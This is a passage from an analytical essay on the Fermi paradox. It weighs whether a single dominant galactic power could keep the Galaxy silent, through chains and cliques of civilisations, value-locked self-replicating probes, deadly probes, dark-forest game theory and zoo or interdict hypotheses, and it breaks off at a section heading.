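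Forgan's conclusion therefore still holds for large populations, where an unbroken chain is very unlikely, but it fails for the smallest. H is not close to zero in any set, since at least 87 per cent of the links hold in every one. His simulated galaxies would have to be run again with the right speed before anyone could rely on them, or on his claim that hegemony is essentially impossible in the Rare Earth model if it requires physical presence. That claim also assumes ships no faster than present human spacecraft, which travel at about a hundred-thousandth of light speed.

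Even from a correct calculation of this kind, we could learn little about a dominant power, because the calculation relies on a chain in which influence passes from each civilisation to the next. Suppose one civilisation arises, and 300 million years later two more arise on opposite sides of the Galaxy, 10,000 years apart. Neither newcomer can have heard from the other, so the chain breaks between them. But if the first civilisation still exists, it has had time to reach both.

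Forgan recognises this exception. He says that a civilisation that lasted long enough could repair the chain wherever it broke, but he thinks this improbable because such a civilisation would have to appear early. A singleton able to prevent every threat to its existence fits this exception. Forgan has no estimate of how long civilisations last and admits that nothing conclusive is known about it, so he gives no strong reason to think a lasting first civilisation improbable.

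### A galaxy of cliques

Forgan's 2016 paper replaces the chain with groups. It places civilisations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy and sorts them by date of arrival. The earliest founds a group and takes in every later civilisation that its signals reach in time, provided both last long enough to communicate. The earliest civilisation left over founds another group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to one. The result would be either a single "Galactic Club" with shared norms or several "cliques", any of which could ignore the others' rules.

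Forgan ran the model 30 times for each choice of parameters. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a standard deviation of a million years, the number of groups settled at about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, every civilisation was in a group of its own until there were more than 300. Forgan concluded that a single club needs civilisations that are numerous, long-lived and close together in time. This contradicts Hair, who thought the first civilisation would find it easier to establish its influence if it had a long period alone.

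The two disagree because civilisations die out in Forgan's model. A founder can lead a group only while the founder survives, so if civilisations arrive over a long period, the later ones escape its influence. Forgan's paper is inconsistent about how long civilisations must last. For 500 of them to form a single club, their average lifetime must be at least about 250,000 years according to the results, but several million according to the abstract. The abstract's figure fits the model better, because 500 arrivals with a standard deviation of a million years would span about six million years, and the founder has to survive until the last one.

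Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would still fail to unite the Galaxy. He bases this on runs in which lifetimes vary widely around a low average, so some civilisations live long by chance, but the first is no more likely to than any other. A first civilisation that never died would do much better under his rules. The farthest sites in the model are 20 kiloparsecs apart, or about 65,000 light years, so its signals would already have reached any civilisation that arose more than 65,000 years after it. The more widely the arrivals were spread over time, the less likely it would be that any civilisation arose sooner than that. Hair is therefore right that a long period without rivals is itself an advantage, provided the first civilisation lasts.

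The third premise leaves out the possibility that several cliques could form independently and one could later subdue the rest. Forgan thinks that if the whole Galaxy does share a policy of avoiding us, some group most likely imposed it by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of others. But such a group would have had to defeat rivals that had already had time to spread, which is much harder than arriving before they exist.

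### Control beyond one galaxy

A first civilisation with enough time to control the Milky Way might also be able to send probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg tried to work out what this would require, assuming technology that does not yet exist but that they believe known physics allows.

"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes dismantling Mercury to get the energy to launch intergalactic probes. Machines on the planet would build a square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine it and put more collectors into orbit around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would supply power to make the next. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, the whole planet could be taken apart in about 31 years. The collectors would then power electromagnetic guns or similar launchers, so the probes would need to carry fuel only for slowing down at their destination.

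A probe's payload would be a self-copying machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume weighs 30 grams. They base this weight on living things, since an acorn of about a gram can build an oak. In the version that needs the most energy, two fusion-powered probes leave for each of 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of light speed. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it for slowing down. If the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, gathering enough energy would take six hours. A more conservative payload of 500 tonnes would raise the time to 11,400 years, which is still short on astronomical timescales.

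These are calculations about imagined machines, and some of the assumptions matter a great deal. A fast probe that hits even a tiny grain of dust would explode, so the senders must launch spares. The number needed per target is

e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For probes at 99 per cent of light speed going to the farthest galaxies they could reach, the answer is about 31. But because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design, and say that ten times as much large-grained dust would make it problematic to go beyond our local group of galaxies.

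If the design works, others could have used it to come here. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, with five billion years to travel, they could have come from 388 million. So, as Hanson notes, even if life arises only once per galaxy, we still have to explain why no civilisation expanding from another galaxy has reached us.

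A power that controlled only the Milky Way could turn away visitors from other galaxies, which would explain why we see none. But that would not explain why the other galaxies also look natural, unless the power had reached them before their own civilisations expanded.

A lead long enough to take control of one galaxy is too short to take control of all the galaxies we can see. In 300 million years, probes at half the speed of light travel 150 million light years. At the density of bright galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a sphere of that radius contains only five or six thousand of them, out of about 170 billion in the observable universe. A civilisation a billion light years away could arise 300 million years after the first and expand for a long time before any probe arrived to stop it. Keeping a distant galaxy looking natural to us is harder still, because the first civilisation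 would have to reach it before the light we now see left it. A head start of several billion years would solve part of the problem, but the first civilisation in our Galaxy need not have been early compared with those in millions of other galaxies.

Travel that takes few resources gives an early civilisation a motive to use whatever lead it has. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, a civilisation content to leave the universe alone might still fear that another would seize it. It would expect others to reason the same way, and so would have good reason to go first. A government might also send out "police probes" to stop dissidents from escaping, because those who left fast enough and far enough ahead could never be caught. So even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might occupy as many as it could.

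### Staying one agency despite the speed of light

Even if the first civilisation reaches every part of its region in time, it must remain a single agency to be a singleton, and the speed of light makes this difficult. In the example with sites 16 kiloparsecs apart, a report of a rebellion takes 52,200 years to reach a government on the other side of the Galaxy. The government's orders take as long to come back, so the rebels have more than 100,000 years to prepare.

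For this reason, Hanson expects the parts of even a single expansion to diverge in culture, language and bodily form. He expects them to be alike where being different would be a serious competitive disadvantage, but this makes it harder for a ruler to impose restraint, because colonists who travel slowly, stop for too long or choose not to multiply are soon outnumbered by those who don't. An episode of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, argues that humans will eventually be too widely dispersed to coordinate, so we may want to settle beforehand some things that should hold for all our descendants.

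Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to prevent internal challenges. This is easy to imagine on one planet, where news travels in a fraction of a second. Across a galaxy, news would take much longer to arrive, so surveillance would work only if every outpost had its own means of enforcement. The local enforcers could then become rivals themselves.

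The best answer to this danger is to give every probe the same goals before it leaves. Bostrom's definition allows for this, since all advanced individuals or cultures would together count as one agency, in his broad sense, if they came to accept fundamentally the same values. Its members would not have to ask a distant capital what to do, because each could work it out from those values. Bostrom has in mind cultures that converge on their own, but values that a single designer built into every probe would have the same effect.

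Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the first civilisation could take control before rivals arose. They point out that Hanson assumes short hops from star to star, with each colony founding the next, so that small changes accumulate over many generations and the fastest-spreading colonies take over. In their design, a civilisation sends probes directly to distant targets, and two or three generations of copying are enough to reach nearly every star. A single decision-maker could set the programming of all the probes and make it unchangeable. Having fewer generations also reduces the risk of copying errors. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its instructions, a line of three generations would keep them intact 97 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a line of 37.

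Gray's doubt that machines could follow their instructions for hundreds of millions of years is harder to answer, because instructions can decay even while a probe sits still. Error correction can help. Suppose a probe's goals take up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. The probe could keep eleven copies, compare them once a year, and restore each bit to the value that most copies share. An error would survive only if six or more copies of the same bit flipped in the same year. Across 100 billion probes, one for each star, the chance of one or more such errors in a billion years would be about 1 in 20,000. The eleven copies would take up very little room, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that DNA can store nearly 10²¹ bits per gram.

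This illustration assumes that errors are independent, and the most dangerous ones may not be. A burst of radiation could damage all eleven copies at once, and a flaw in the original design would be copied perfectly into every probe. An enemy who learned to subvert one probe could subvert the others. Even perfect copies may fight each other if their goal is "preserve yourself", because each is trying to preserve a different machine. They would need a goal that means the same thing for all of them, such as keeping every young civilisation within its own planetary system.

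Faithful copying would nonetheless remove much of the basis for Hanson's prediction of divergence, because selection needs inherited differences. Hanson also says that his evolutionary model need not apply if our descendants stop competing among themselves. His prediction is persuasive for a society whose members reproduce, learn and change their minds, but much less so for machines designed to do none of these.

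But a power that relied on such machines would find it hard to change its policy. If the probes met something their makers had not foreseen, they could wait for new instructions, but these would take tens of thousands of years to spread, and different regions would follow different rules in the meantime. If the probes instead decided for themselves, separate outposts might reach different conclusions and begin to diverge again, which the design was meant to prevent.

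## Suppression by destruction: probes that kill newcomers

Probes that cannot wait for orders need a simple standing instruction. The simplest one that would keep a region free of rivals is to destroy every civilisation they detect. The idea comes from fiction. In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, self-replicating machines roam the Galaxy destroying all life. Brin brought it into the scientific debate in his 1983 review, under the name "deadly probes".

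Brin's *Xenology* describes two ways such machines might be released. A civilisation might release them by accident, as in Saberhagen, or a paranoid species might send them out deliberately so that no competitor could arise anywhere. Brin credits the second idea to the writer Gregory Benford. The probes would copy themselves until they filled the Galaxy, and would home in on any new radio traffic with powerful bombs. Probes that were not built as weapons might also become dangerous by accident. Science Frontiers reports that in 1982 some readers of Physics Today replied to Tipler that radiation in space could alter a machine's programs and so change its objectives.

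The deliberate version clearly involves a ruler, at least at the start. In the accidental version, the machines may have killed their makers first. But if all the machines follow the same goal and nobody can defeat them, they still count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, so a dominant power could consist of machines whose makers died long ago.

Brin rated the hypothesis highly because it fits the usual expectations about life. Intelligence and technology could be common, and other civilisations could be as eager to travel as Hart supposed, yet we would see none of them because the probes would kill them all soon after they discovered radio. The hypothesis also needs only one hostile civilisation. Brin supposed that one species in 10,000 might be xenophobic enough. If so, the chance that at least one has existed is about 10 per cent among 1,000 civilisations, 63 per cent among 10,000,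 and almost 100 per cent among 100,000. Diversity among civilisations therefore makes this hypothesis more likely, although it undermines Hart's "sociological explanations".

For these reasons Brin counted deadly probes among the few hypotheses that fit both observation and his principle of non-exclusiveness. A hypothesis can pass that test and still be improbable, and our own survival is some evidence against machines that kill everyone.

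### Whether civilisations would tolerate replicators

In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Sagan and Newman answered Tipler by arguing that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. According to a forum post, *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, their reason was that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their home world or to reproduce beyond any reasonable limit. Sagan and Newman also suggested that civilisations would destroy any unrestrained replicators that others let loose.

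The first half of this argument fails Brin's test, since one careless civilisation could release the machines. The second half needs only one competent police force, but that force would have to act before the probes multiplied. A civilisation that learned of the outbreak late could catch up only by building replicators of its own. An effective defence against deadly probes might therefore be a second armed network spread across the Galaxy, with different targets. Such a network would explain why no probes have settled here, but not the lack of signals, because its builders would have no reason to attack civilisations that merely broadcast.

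### One killer, or many hiding from one another

The dark forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that civilisations are numerous and hide from one another. Each stays quiet for fear of a stronger one, and some attack whatever they find. In this scenario, no civilisation is dominant. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) treats hiding and pre-emptive killing as alternative strategies with the same motive. An attacker flying close enough to light speed would arrive just after the first signal of its approach, 0.15 seconds later in one example, so a victim would have almost no time to respond.

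*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) proposes that something like natural selection could quieten the sky without anyone planning it. If life is common, and species from different planets sometimes meet, and these meetings often destroy or silence one of them, the survivors will tend to be inconspicuous. Some will have hidden out of prudence, some will have lacked the initiative to broadcast or travel, and some will have been too unfamiliar in form for anyone to recognise as alive. Selection would then be the mechanism that enforces conformity, in Brin's terms.

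The killing would not have to be very fast. If 10,000 civilisations arise at the steady rate considered earlier, and each is visible for 10,000 years before someone destroys it, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any of them is visible at a given moment.

Kent noticed that his hypothesis risks contradicting itself. An attack can reveal the attacker, because a planet that suddenly falls silent may have new occupants. The attacker could make it look as if the victims had destroyed themselves, but this would be less believable if several neighbours seemed to do so within a short time. If the danger of exposure deters every attacker, noisy civilisations survive and the hypothesis no longer explains the silence. Kent answers that species would differ in caution, so selection would make conspicuous civilisations much rarer without eliminating them. He adds that even a species in hiding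 has a reason to destroy a noisy neighbour, because the neighbour might draw predators to the area.

Kent also doubts that such a contest would continue without a winner. If no predator dominates now, any that tried must have failed, and he asks why whoever defeated them did not take over. In one of his scenarios, a single dominant predator stays as stealthy as possible to avoid unnecessary risk. A dark forest might therefore be only a stage before one power dominates. Kent has no model of how often this would happen, and he thinks a convincing one would be very hard to build.

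Game theory gives less support to a first strike than the dark forest hypothesis assumes. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first and found that ten assume that all the players are known. In Dam's own model, a civilisation can never be sure it has found everyone nearby. An unseen third party may attack it, help it, or strike the neighbour it fears.

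In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack at every step after the first. The civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step without attacks. The neighbour's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the civilisation's own strikes 90 per cent. Over three steps, if no third party acts, the civilisation can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If it puts the probability of a third party acting at 44.5 per cent or less, striking is the better choice whatever else it believes. Over two hundred later steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, the best choice depends on what the civilisation thinks third parties would do.

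Dam's result undermines the claim that striking first is always rational, though it does not show that striking first is a mistake. The result matters less for a dominant power, which has watched its whole region and has more reason to think that no third party is left there. Such a power can therefore kill newcomers with less risk than a civilisation in a dark forest would face.

### Why the killers would not also colonise

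Hanson can imagine predatory probes but finds it hard to see why they would not also colonise the systems they visit. If colonising took little effort, it would give them more probes and deny resources to competitors. If they could hide where they came from, nobody could retaliate against their home. A Galaxy patrolled by such probes should therefore look settled. Newcomers would then die as a side effect of expansion, which is a different hypothesis.

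One possible reply is that colonies are easy to see and could expose a killer to attack. That gives a predator with rivals good reason to hide, but a dominant power has no rivals within its reach. It would have to be hiding from powers farther away, or from newcomers who might prepare if they knew an attack was coming.

A better reply is that Hanson's reasoning applies only to probes that compete with one another, or whose designer wanted as much security as possible. A probe whose single instruction is to destroy transmitters needs no more material once there are enough probes to do the job. If the probes copy that instruction faithfully, competition among them will not turn them into colonists.

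But this makes the accidental version harder to believe. A fault that removed the limit on reproduction would produce the cancer that Sagan and Newman feared, and its effects would be conspicuous. So the fault must have made the probes lethal without removing that limit. In the deliberate version, a species so worried about competitors that it killed them all must have chosen to leave nearly all the Galaxy's resources unused. Both versions are possible, but each adds an assumption, which lowers the starting probability of the hypothesis.

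### Two billion years of oxygen

A power that wanted no rivals could also act long before any rival built a radio. Oxygen reacts with rocks and other gases, so a planet keeps a large amount of it in its air only if something keeps replacing it, as life does on Earth. By Hanson's dates, Earth's atmosphere became rich in oxygen roughly 2 billion years ago, and distant astronomers could have detected the change ever since. Even at a tenth of light speed, probes have had time to cover the Galaxy about a thousand times over.

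For about two billion years, only simple cells lived on Earth. Nobody sterilised the planet in that time, and Brin finds no sign of even a careless visit. A visiting ship could have changed the history of life just by dumping its waste.

A defender can say that the probes ignore life until it develops technology. If life is common and intelligence is rare, sterilising every living planet would take a great deal of effort to prevent a few rivals. Waiting for technology to appear is risky, though, because a civilisation that has it might fight back. A power with a probe already in the system could remove the danger with little effort by redirecting an asteroid, and Brin notes that nobody could tell an aimed impact from a natural one.

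Another defence relies on an observation selection effect. Observers can exist only on planets that the probes have spared, so we would not be here if they had sterilised the Earth. But the hypothesis can be true only if the probes tolerate life, miss some planets, or arrived in our region recently, because our existence rules out a power that reliably sterilises every living world within its reach.

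### Ninety years of radio

The version in which probes attack soon after a civilisation discovers radio is easier to test. We have leaked radio into space for about 90 years. A probe among the planets would have received our first broadcasts within hours. A probe at another star has to wait for the signal, and its response then has to travel back. Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals*, give the greatest distance from which a response can have arrived after a time t:

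R = t × cv / (c + v)

Here c is the speed of light and v is the speed of the response. If the response also travels at light speed, as a beam weapon would, R is half of 90 light years, or 45 light years. At the density Siraj and Loeb use, a sphere of that radius contains about 33 Sun-like stars. Stars of all kinds, most of them dim red dwarfs, are roughly thirty times as common, so the sphere contains about 1,000 stars in total.

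The table gives original estimates of the probability that we would have survived this long. They assume that every star, including the Sun, has the same chance of hosting a probe, and that every probe detects our first broadcasts, acts at once and succeeds.

| Speed of response | Greatest distance | Stars, with the Sun | Survival if 1 star in 100 has a probe | Survival if 1 in 1,000 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
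| Light speed | 45 light years | about 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| Half light speed | 30 light years | about 300 | 5% | 74% |
| A tenth | 8.2 light years | 6 | 94% | 99.4% |
| A hundredth | 0.9 light years | 1 | 99% | 99.9% |

If every star had a working probe of this kind, one would be here and we would be dead, whatever the probes' speed. So our survival is strong evidence against probes stationed everywhere that attack at the first sign of radio. It is much weaker evidence against sparse probes that have to travel. If one star in 100 has a probe, the nearest is typically about 18 light years away. At a tenth of light speed, it would arrive about 200 years after our first broadcasts, more than a century from now.

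Assuming that every probe detects us from the start also makes our survival look more significant than it is. Ordinary broadcasts are weak at interstellar distances, and our strongest transmissions are narrow beams that miss most stars. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023) found that signals sent to the spacecraft Voyager 1 and New Horizons had not yet reached any star. Deliberate messages are also too recent to provide much evidence. Kent mentions some sent to stars 30 to 75 light years away, so even a reply at light speed would arrive 60 to 150 years after the message was sent.

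A sparse network must still reach newcomers before they become too strong. If that takes 1,000 years from their first broadcasts, a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed must start within 91 light years of them, a sphere containing about 9,000 stars. Coverage must be nearly perfect, because a single civilisation that escaped could fill the Galaxy. If 10,000 civilisations arise and the probes are scattered at random, one probe for every 650 stars would give a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. That is about 150 million probes for the whole Galaxy, few enough that our survival for 90 years after our first broadcasts would not be surprising.

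If newcomers become too strong within a century, the same probes must start within about 9 light years of their targets, and only ten stars besides the Sun are that close to us. The power would then need a probe at about 72 per cent of all stars to be equally sure of stopping every newcomer, and our chance of surviving for 90 years would have been about 1 in 2,000. The radio objection is therefore strong if newcomers become dangerous within decades, but weak if they take centuries.

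Siraj and Loeb are more reassuring, expecting no reply from other civilisations by signal for about 2,600 years, or by probes travelling at a tenth of light speed for about 8,100, even on very optimistic assumptions about how common such civilisations are. But they assume that the responders arise independently on Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars. Their waiting times do not apply to a dominant power, which could have put its probes near any star long before we existed.

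The probes might also wait to attack until some step later than radio, such as the launch of our first starship. Our survival would then be no evidence against them, even if one is already in the solar system. But if a dominant power let young civilisations broadcast for thousands of years, there would be more of them for us to hear. This would therefore explain the lack of visitors better than the lack of signals.

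### Copying errors

Copying errors might stop the probes from working or make them attack one another. Malfunctions alone would have to be very common to stop the expansion. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that the expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe makes two copies, more than half of the copies would have to fail before the number of probes began to fall.

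Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that mutated probes might prey on the others, as *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) reports. The standard way to study this is with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals. With x prey and y predators, they are:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = gxy − hy

The prey multiply at rate a and die when they meet predators. The predators multiply by consuming prey and die off at rate h without them. The two populations balance at x = h/g prey and y = a/b predators, both above zero. Otherwise they rise and fall in cycles. For small swings, a cycle lasts 2π/√(ah), or about 63,000 years if a and h are both 1 per 10,000 years. In this model the predators never eliminate their prey.

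Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied predator-prey equations to probes moving through a network of stars. He found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey survived. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a geometrical reason to expect this. The original probes spread in all directions at top speed. The predators start later, fly no faster and must also stop to copy themselves, so they cannot overtake prey in every direction at once.

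*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) likewise concludes that mutation cannot explain the Fermi paradox, but it identifies a more vulnerable design. If the same part of a probe's program controls both how it finds resources and how it recognises its own kind, one mutation might produce predators that feed only on the original probes. The population might then rise and fall in cycles instead of growing exponentially.

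These models suggest that errors could not explain why we see no probes at all. Deadly probes would probably survive their own mutations too, but their large numbers would make them harder to hide.

The instruction to kill is more fragile than the ability to copy. A fault that stops a probe from copying itself disappears with that probe, but one that only stops it from attacking newcomers passes to all its descendants. Over many generations, harmless probes would accumulate, and newcomers near them would survive. Error correction of the kind described earlier could prevent this, but only if the designers built it in from the start. Probes that kept a region clear for a billion years would therefore more likely be the work of a careful and hostile designer than an accident.

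## Suppression by prohibition: a ruler that hides and keeps others away

A dominant power could suppress young civilisations without killing them, by forbidding them to spread and keeping everyone else away from them. This would explain why we have survived. In *The Zoo Hypothesis*, the radio astronomer John Ball (1973) made a proposal of this kind, suggesting that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that it does not interact with us because it has set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo.

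### Who forbids contact, and why

Ball left open who had made this decision. According to *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012), the decision-maker could be a single species or an authority shared by several, and a few scientists might still study us discreetly. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), Ball argued that older civilisations surely know about us, because we will start cataloguing the Galaxy's living worlds as soon as we can and they have had far longer to do it. For a motive, he cited Kuiper and Morris, who wrote in 1977 that full contact with a superior civilisation would abort our further development, since a species that could ask for every answer would have little left to discover. Ball thought that avoiding open contact was probably good for both sides.

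Martyn Fogg proposed the closely related interdict hypothesis in 1987. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, treats both it and Ball's hypothesis as a uniform policy under which advanced civilisations avoid all contact with newcomers and stay hidden from them. Hanson cites Fogg for the idea that some places might be left unsettled as nature preserves because they generate information. Settling an untouched world would destroy what could be learned from it.

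Neither hypothesis necessarily describes a dominant power. The keeper of a reserve might exclude visitors but let us leave whenever we liked. It suppresses rivals only if it also stops the civilisations inside from expanding, or hides other civilisations from them. The motive Ball proposes fits suppression poorly, since a keeper that wants us to mature undisturbed has no obvious reason to confine us afterwards, whereas one that wants the Galaxy to stay natural does. Whatever its motive, the keeper has to intercept ships, silence transmissions, and prevent its own members from trespassing or revealing themselves.

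### How one defector could end the concealment

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) points out that if the ban rests on an agreement, a single civilisation can end our isolation by breaking it and contacting us. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) adds, citing Brin, that the rule has to hold almost everywhere, because stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates and so our neighbours change.

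The ban may also have to hold for billions of years. A ban with a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing in any year would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, but over 2 billion years we should expect about 2,000 lapses. Amri Wandel, whose work Centauri Dreams discusses, shortens the time by supposing that the watchers care mainly about technological societies. They would then have had to hide for a few thousand years at most. This makes concealment easier to believe, but somebody could have settled the Earth at any time before that.

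In *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), the astronomer Ben Zuckerman argues that visitors would have had no reason to hide from dinosaurs, trees and fish, so by the time humans appeared they would have been living all over the solar system in plain sight. This is a good objection to watchers who started hiding late, but it is weaker against a ruler who wanted from the beginning to leave living worlds alone. Zuckerman also claims that nobody could detect life on Earth even from the nearest stars, which overlooks the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

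In *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021), Zuckerman objects that the zoo hypothesis puts humans at the centre, contrary to the Copernican principle that we should not assume our position is special. But the hypothesis does not make Earth special if the same rule protects every young world.

### Barlow's zones of control

A single ruler removes the need for an agreement. Ronald Bracewell had already imagined a "pre-emptive civilisation" that arose early and set the rules for all the others. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), the mathematician Martin Barlow worked out roughly when one civilisation could reach that position.

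He describes the Galaxy by two numbers. T is the average time between the rise of one probe-launching civilisation and the next, and L is the time for which such a civilisation, or its probes, remain active. His probes fly at a hundredth of light speed in hops of 100 light years, and spend 1,000 years at each stop building more. As a fraction of light speed, the frontier therefore advances at

100 / (1,000 + 100/0.01) ≈ 0.009

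and crosses the Galaxy in about ten million years. If T is at least that long, and L is at least as long as T, Barlow expects "galactic hegemony". One civilisation would know of every newcomer and could control its growth.

T is only an average, however. If civilisations arise at random and T is exactly ten million years, there is a 37 per cent chance that no rival appears anywhere while the first is still exploring. If T is 100 million years, the chance is 90 per cent. A long lead like the one Hair calculated would give the first civilisation more than enough time to finish exploring before a rival appeared.

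When civilisations arise more often than this, several may fill the Galaxy between them. If one arises every million years, for example, Barlow's formula implies that their probes would cover it provided each civilisation lasts about 5 million years. He considers what might happen where they meet:

- They might ignore one another and mingle, but then we would expect to find many probes in the solar system.
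- They might fight. An all-out war would have used up planets and the gas clouds that form stars, and both are still here.
- They might agree on borders. A probe that crossed one would have to brake, which takes so much energy that the owner would notice, and the owner could then quarantine or disable it.

If civilisations kept borders, we would lie in just one civilisation's zone of control, as we would under a hegemony. That civilisation would decide whether anyone visited us, however many others there were. Barlow concludes that this weakens some objections to the zoo hypothesis, which he suspects is unpopular partly because it offends human dignity.

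His argument explains the absence of visitors well, but not the absence of signals, because signals can cross a border. If only our owner wants to stay hidden, we should still be able to hear the other civilisations. The treaty would have to cover transmissions too, and every party would have to keep to it. Only a ruler of the whole Galaxy would not depend on other parties, and it would still have to keep its own population quiet.

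Detecting trespassers may also be harder than Barlow suggests. His probe weighs ten million tonnes with its fuel, and at a hundredth of light speed it carries roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in 75 years. At the same speed, the 30-gram payload that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined carries only about as much energy as three tonnes of oil. An owner watching for probes as they brake might never see one that small. A ruler with agents at every star could stop such a probe before launch, but a power that guards only its own borders could not.

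The writer James Cambias raises a different problem in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024). Anyone who wants to keep others out of a region has to tell them so. Shooting at their ships is a poor way to do that, and a civilisation that controls many star systems may shoot back. A dominant power has no equals within its reach, so it could warn or punish local civilisations without risking a war it might lose. But it may have equals farther away, and it would have to warn them without our overhearing and be strong enough to make them comply.

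### Hanson's condition for a natural-looking universe

In a 1998 essay, Hanson examines what it would take to keep the whole visible universe looking natural. A single conservationist government, which he likens to Imperial China's, could do it only if it could travel faster than light. Hanson also has to assume a finite, closed universe, so that one civilisation can be the first in all of it.

He mentions a warp drive as one possible means of travel. Long wormholes that already existed might be enough, but wormholes that the civilisation made itself would not be, because their ends would have to travel at ordinary speeds.

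Without such travel, the scenario works only if most civilisations favour conservation on their own and the exceptions are too small and sparse for us to have noticed the regions they have changed.

A ruler of the Milky Way alone could manage with slower travel. But Hanson notes that if others had rebuilt the neighbouring galaxies while this ruler protected ours, our galaxy should look different from them, and it doesn't.

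He has no objection to nature preserves as such. If settled stars looked natural, we would need no special theory to explain why a few places had been left wild and why we lived in one. He is sceptical of what he calls a "common zoo", in which nearly all the matter we can see is a preserve. The more wild places there are, the less there is to learn from an additional one, and groups that use more of their resources gain an advantage over those that don't. Everyone would also have to share a taste for untouched preserves, because we might see a partly altered "garden".

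The common zoo would also need a police force with extraordinary reach, because space is so vast that keeping poachers from slipping into a preserve and colonising it should take substantial resources. Stopping broadcasters would be even harder. Hanson cites a calculation that the energy of a single star could power an intermittent, very narrow-band signal that a civilisation like ours could detect from anywhere in the universe, so one renegade with one star could reveal what everyone else was hiding. Hanson describes the common zoo because it is among the most plausible explanations he can construct from social behaviour alone, but he does not find it especially plausible, and he uses it to show how extreme such explanations have to be.

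Fear might give civilisations the shared motive that the common zoo lacks. In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, the physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera (2005) suggests that advanced civilisations already occupy all typical galaxies, or large parts of them, and that primitive civilisations live inside their territory without knowing it, perhaps as protected species. She conjectures that advanced civilisations generally camouflage their planets because some of the others are aggressive. Fear explains hidden planets better than untouched stars, because a civilisation afraid of its neighbours has good reason to use all the energy it can get. The strongest aggressors would also have the least reason to hide.

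### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, reviewed the attempted solutions to the Fermi paradox and narrowed them to two: either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. They think humanity may be able to tell which is true within the next half-century if it keeps exploring.

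Crawford (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if civilisations have been common, deliberate concealment is the most plausible explanation for why none has ever taken the Earth for its own purposes. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, so if technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, other civilisations should have a head start of about 2.5 billion years. On the most optimistic reading of the Drake equation, one civilisation arises every year and about ten billion have existed so far.

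He still doubts it, because he sees no reason why so many civilisations would all keep the same rules, and he concludes that civilisations are probably rare. His objection applies to an agreement among equals but not to rules imposed by one early ruler. The zoo hypothesis is therefore most likely to survive his objection if it includes such a ruler, though it must then also assume that somebody gained control and kept it.

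There may also be more than two possibilities. Deadly probes could keep the Galaxy quiet without any zoo, and Barlow allows a third answer, that all civilisations die too soon to visit anyone. He notes that this requires every civilisation to be short-lived, so Brin's test applies to it as well.

Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) criticises Crawford and Schulze-Makuch for presupposing a kind of galactic government, and compares that government's policy with the "Prime Directive" of *Star Trek*, which forbids interference with less advanced peoples. The magazine regards this as a human idea projected onto aliens, and objects to treating a lack of evidence as a sign that aliens are present. Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, found no support in human history for an ethic of non-interference, and no evidence that we would adopt one if we colonised the stars.

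Drake's point is strong if nearly every civilisation must share the ethic, but a dominant power requires only one unusual civilisation. The complaint about government is also weaker here, because a dominant power is a government by definition and defenders of the hypothesis openly assume that one exists. They still need a reason besides the silence to believe that it does.

### Hanson's relatives from the same nursery

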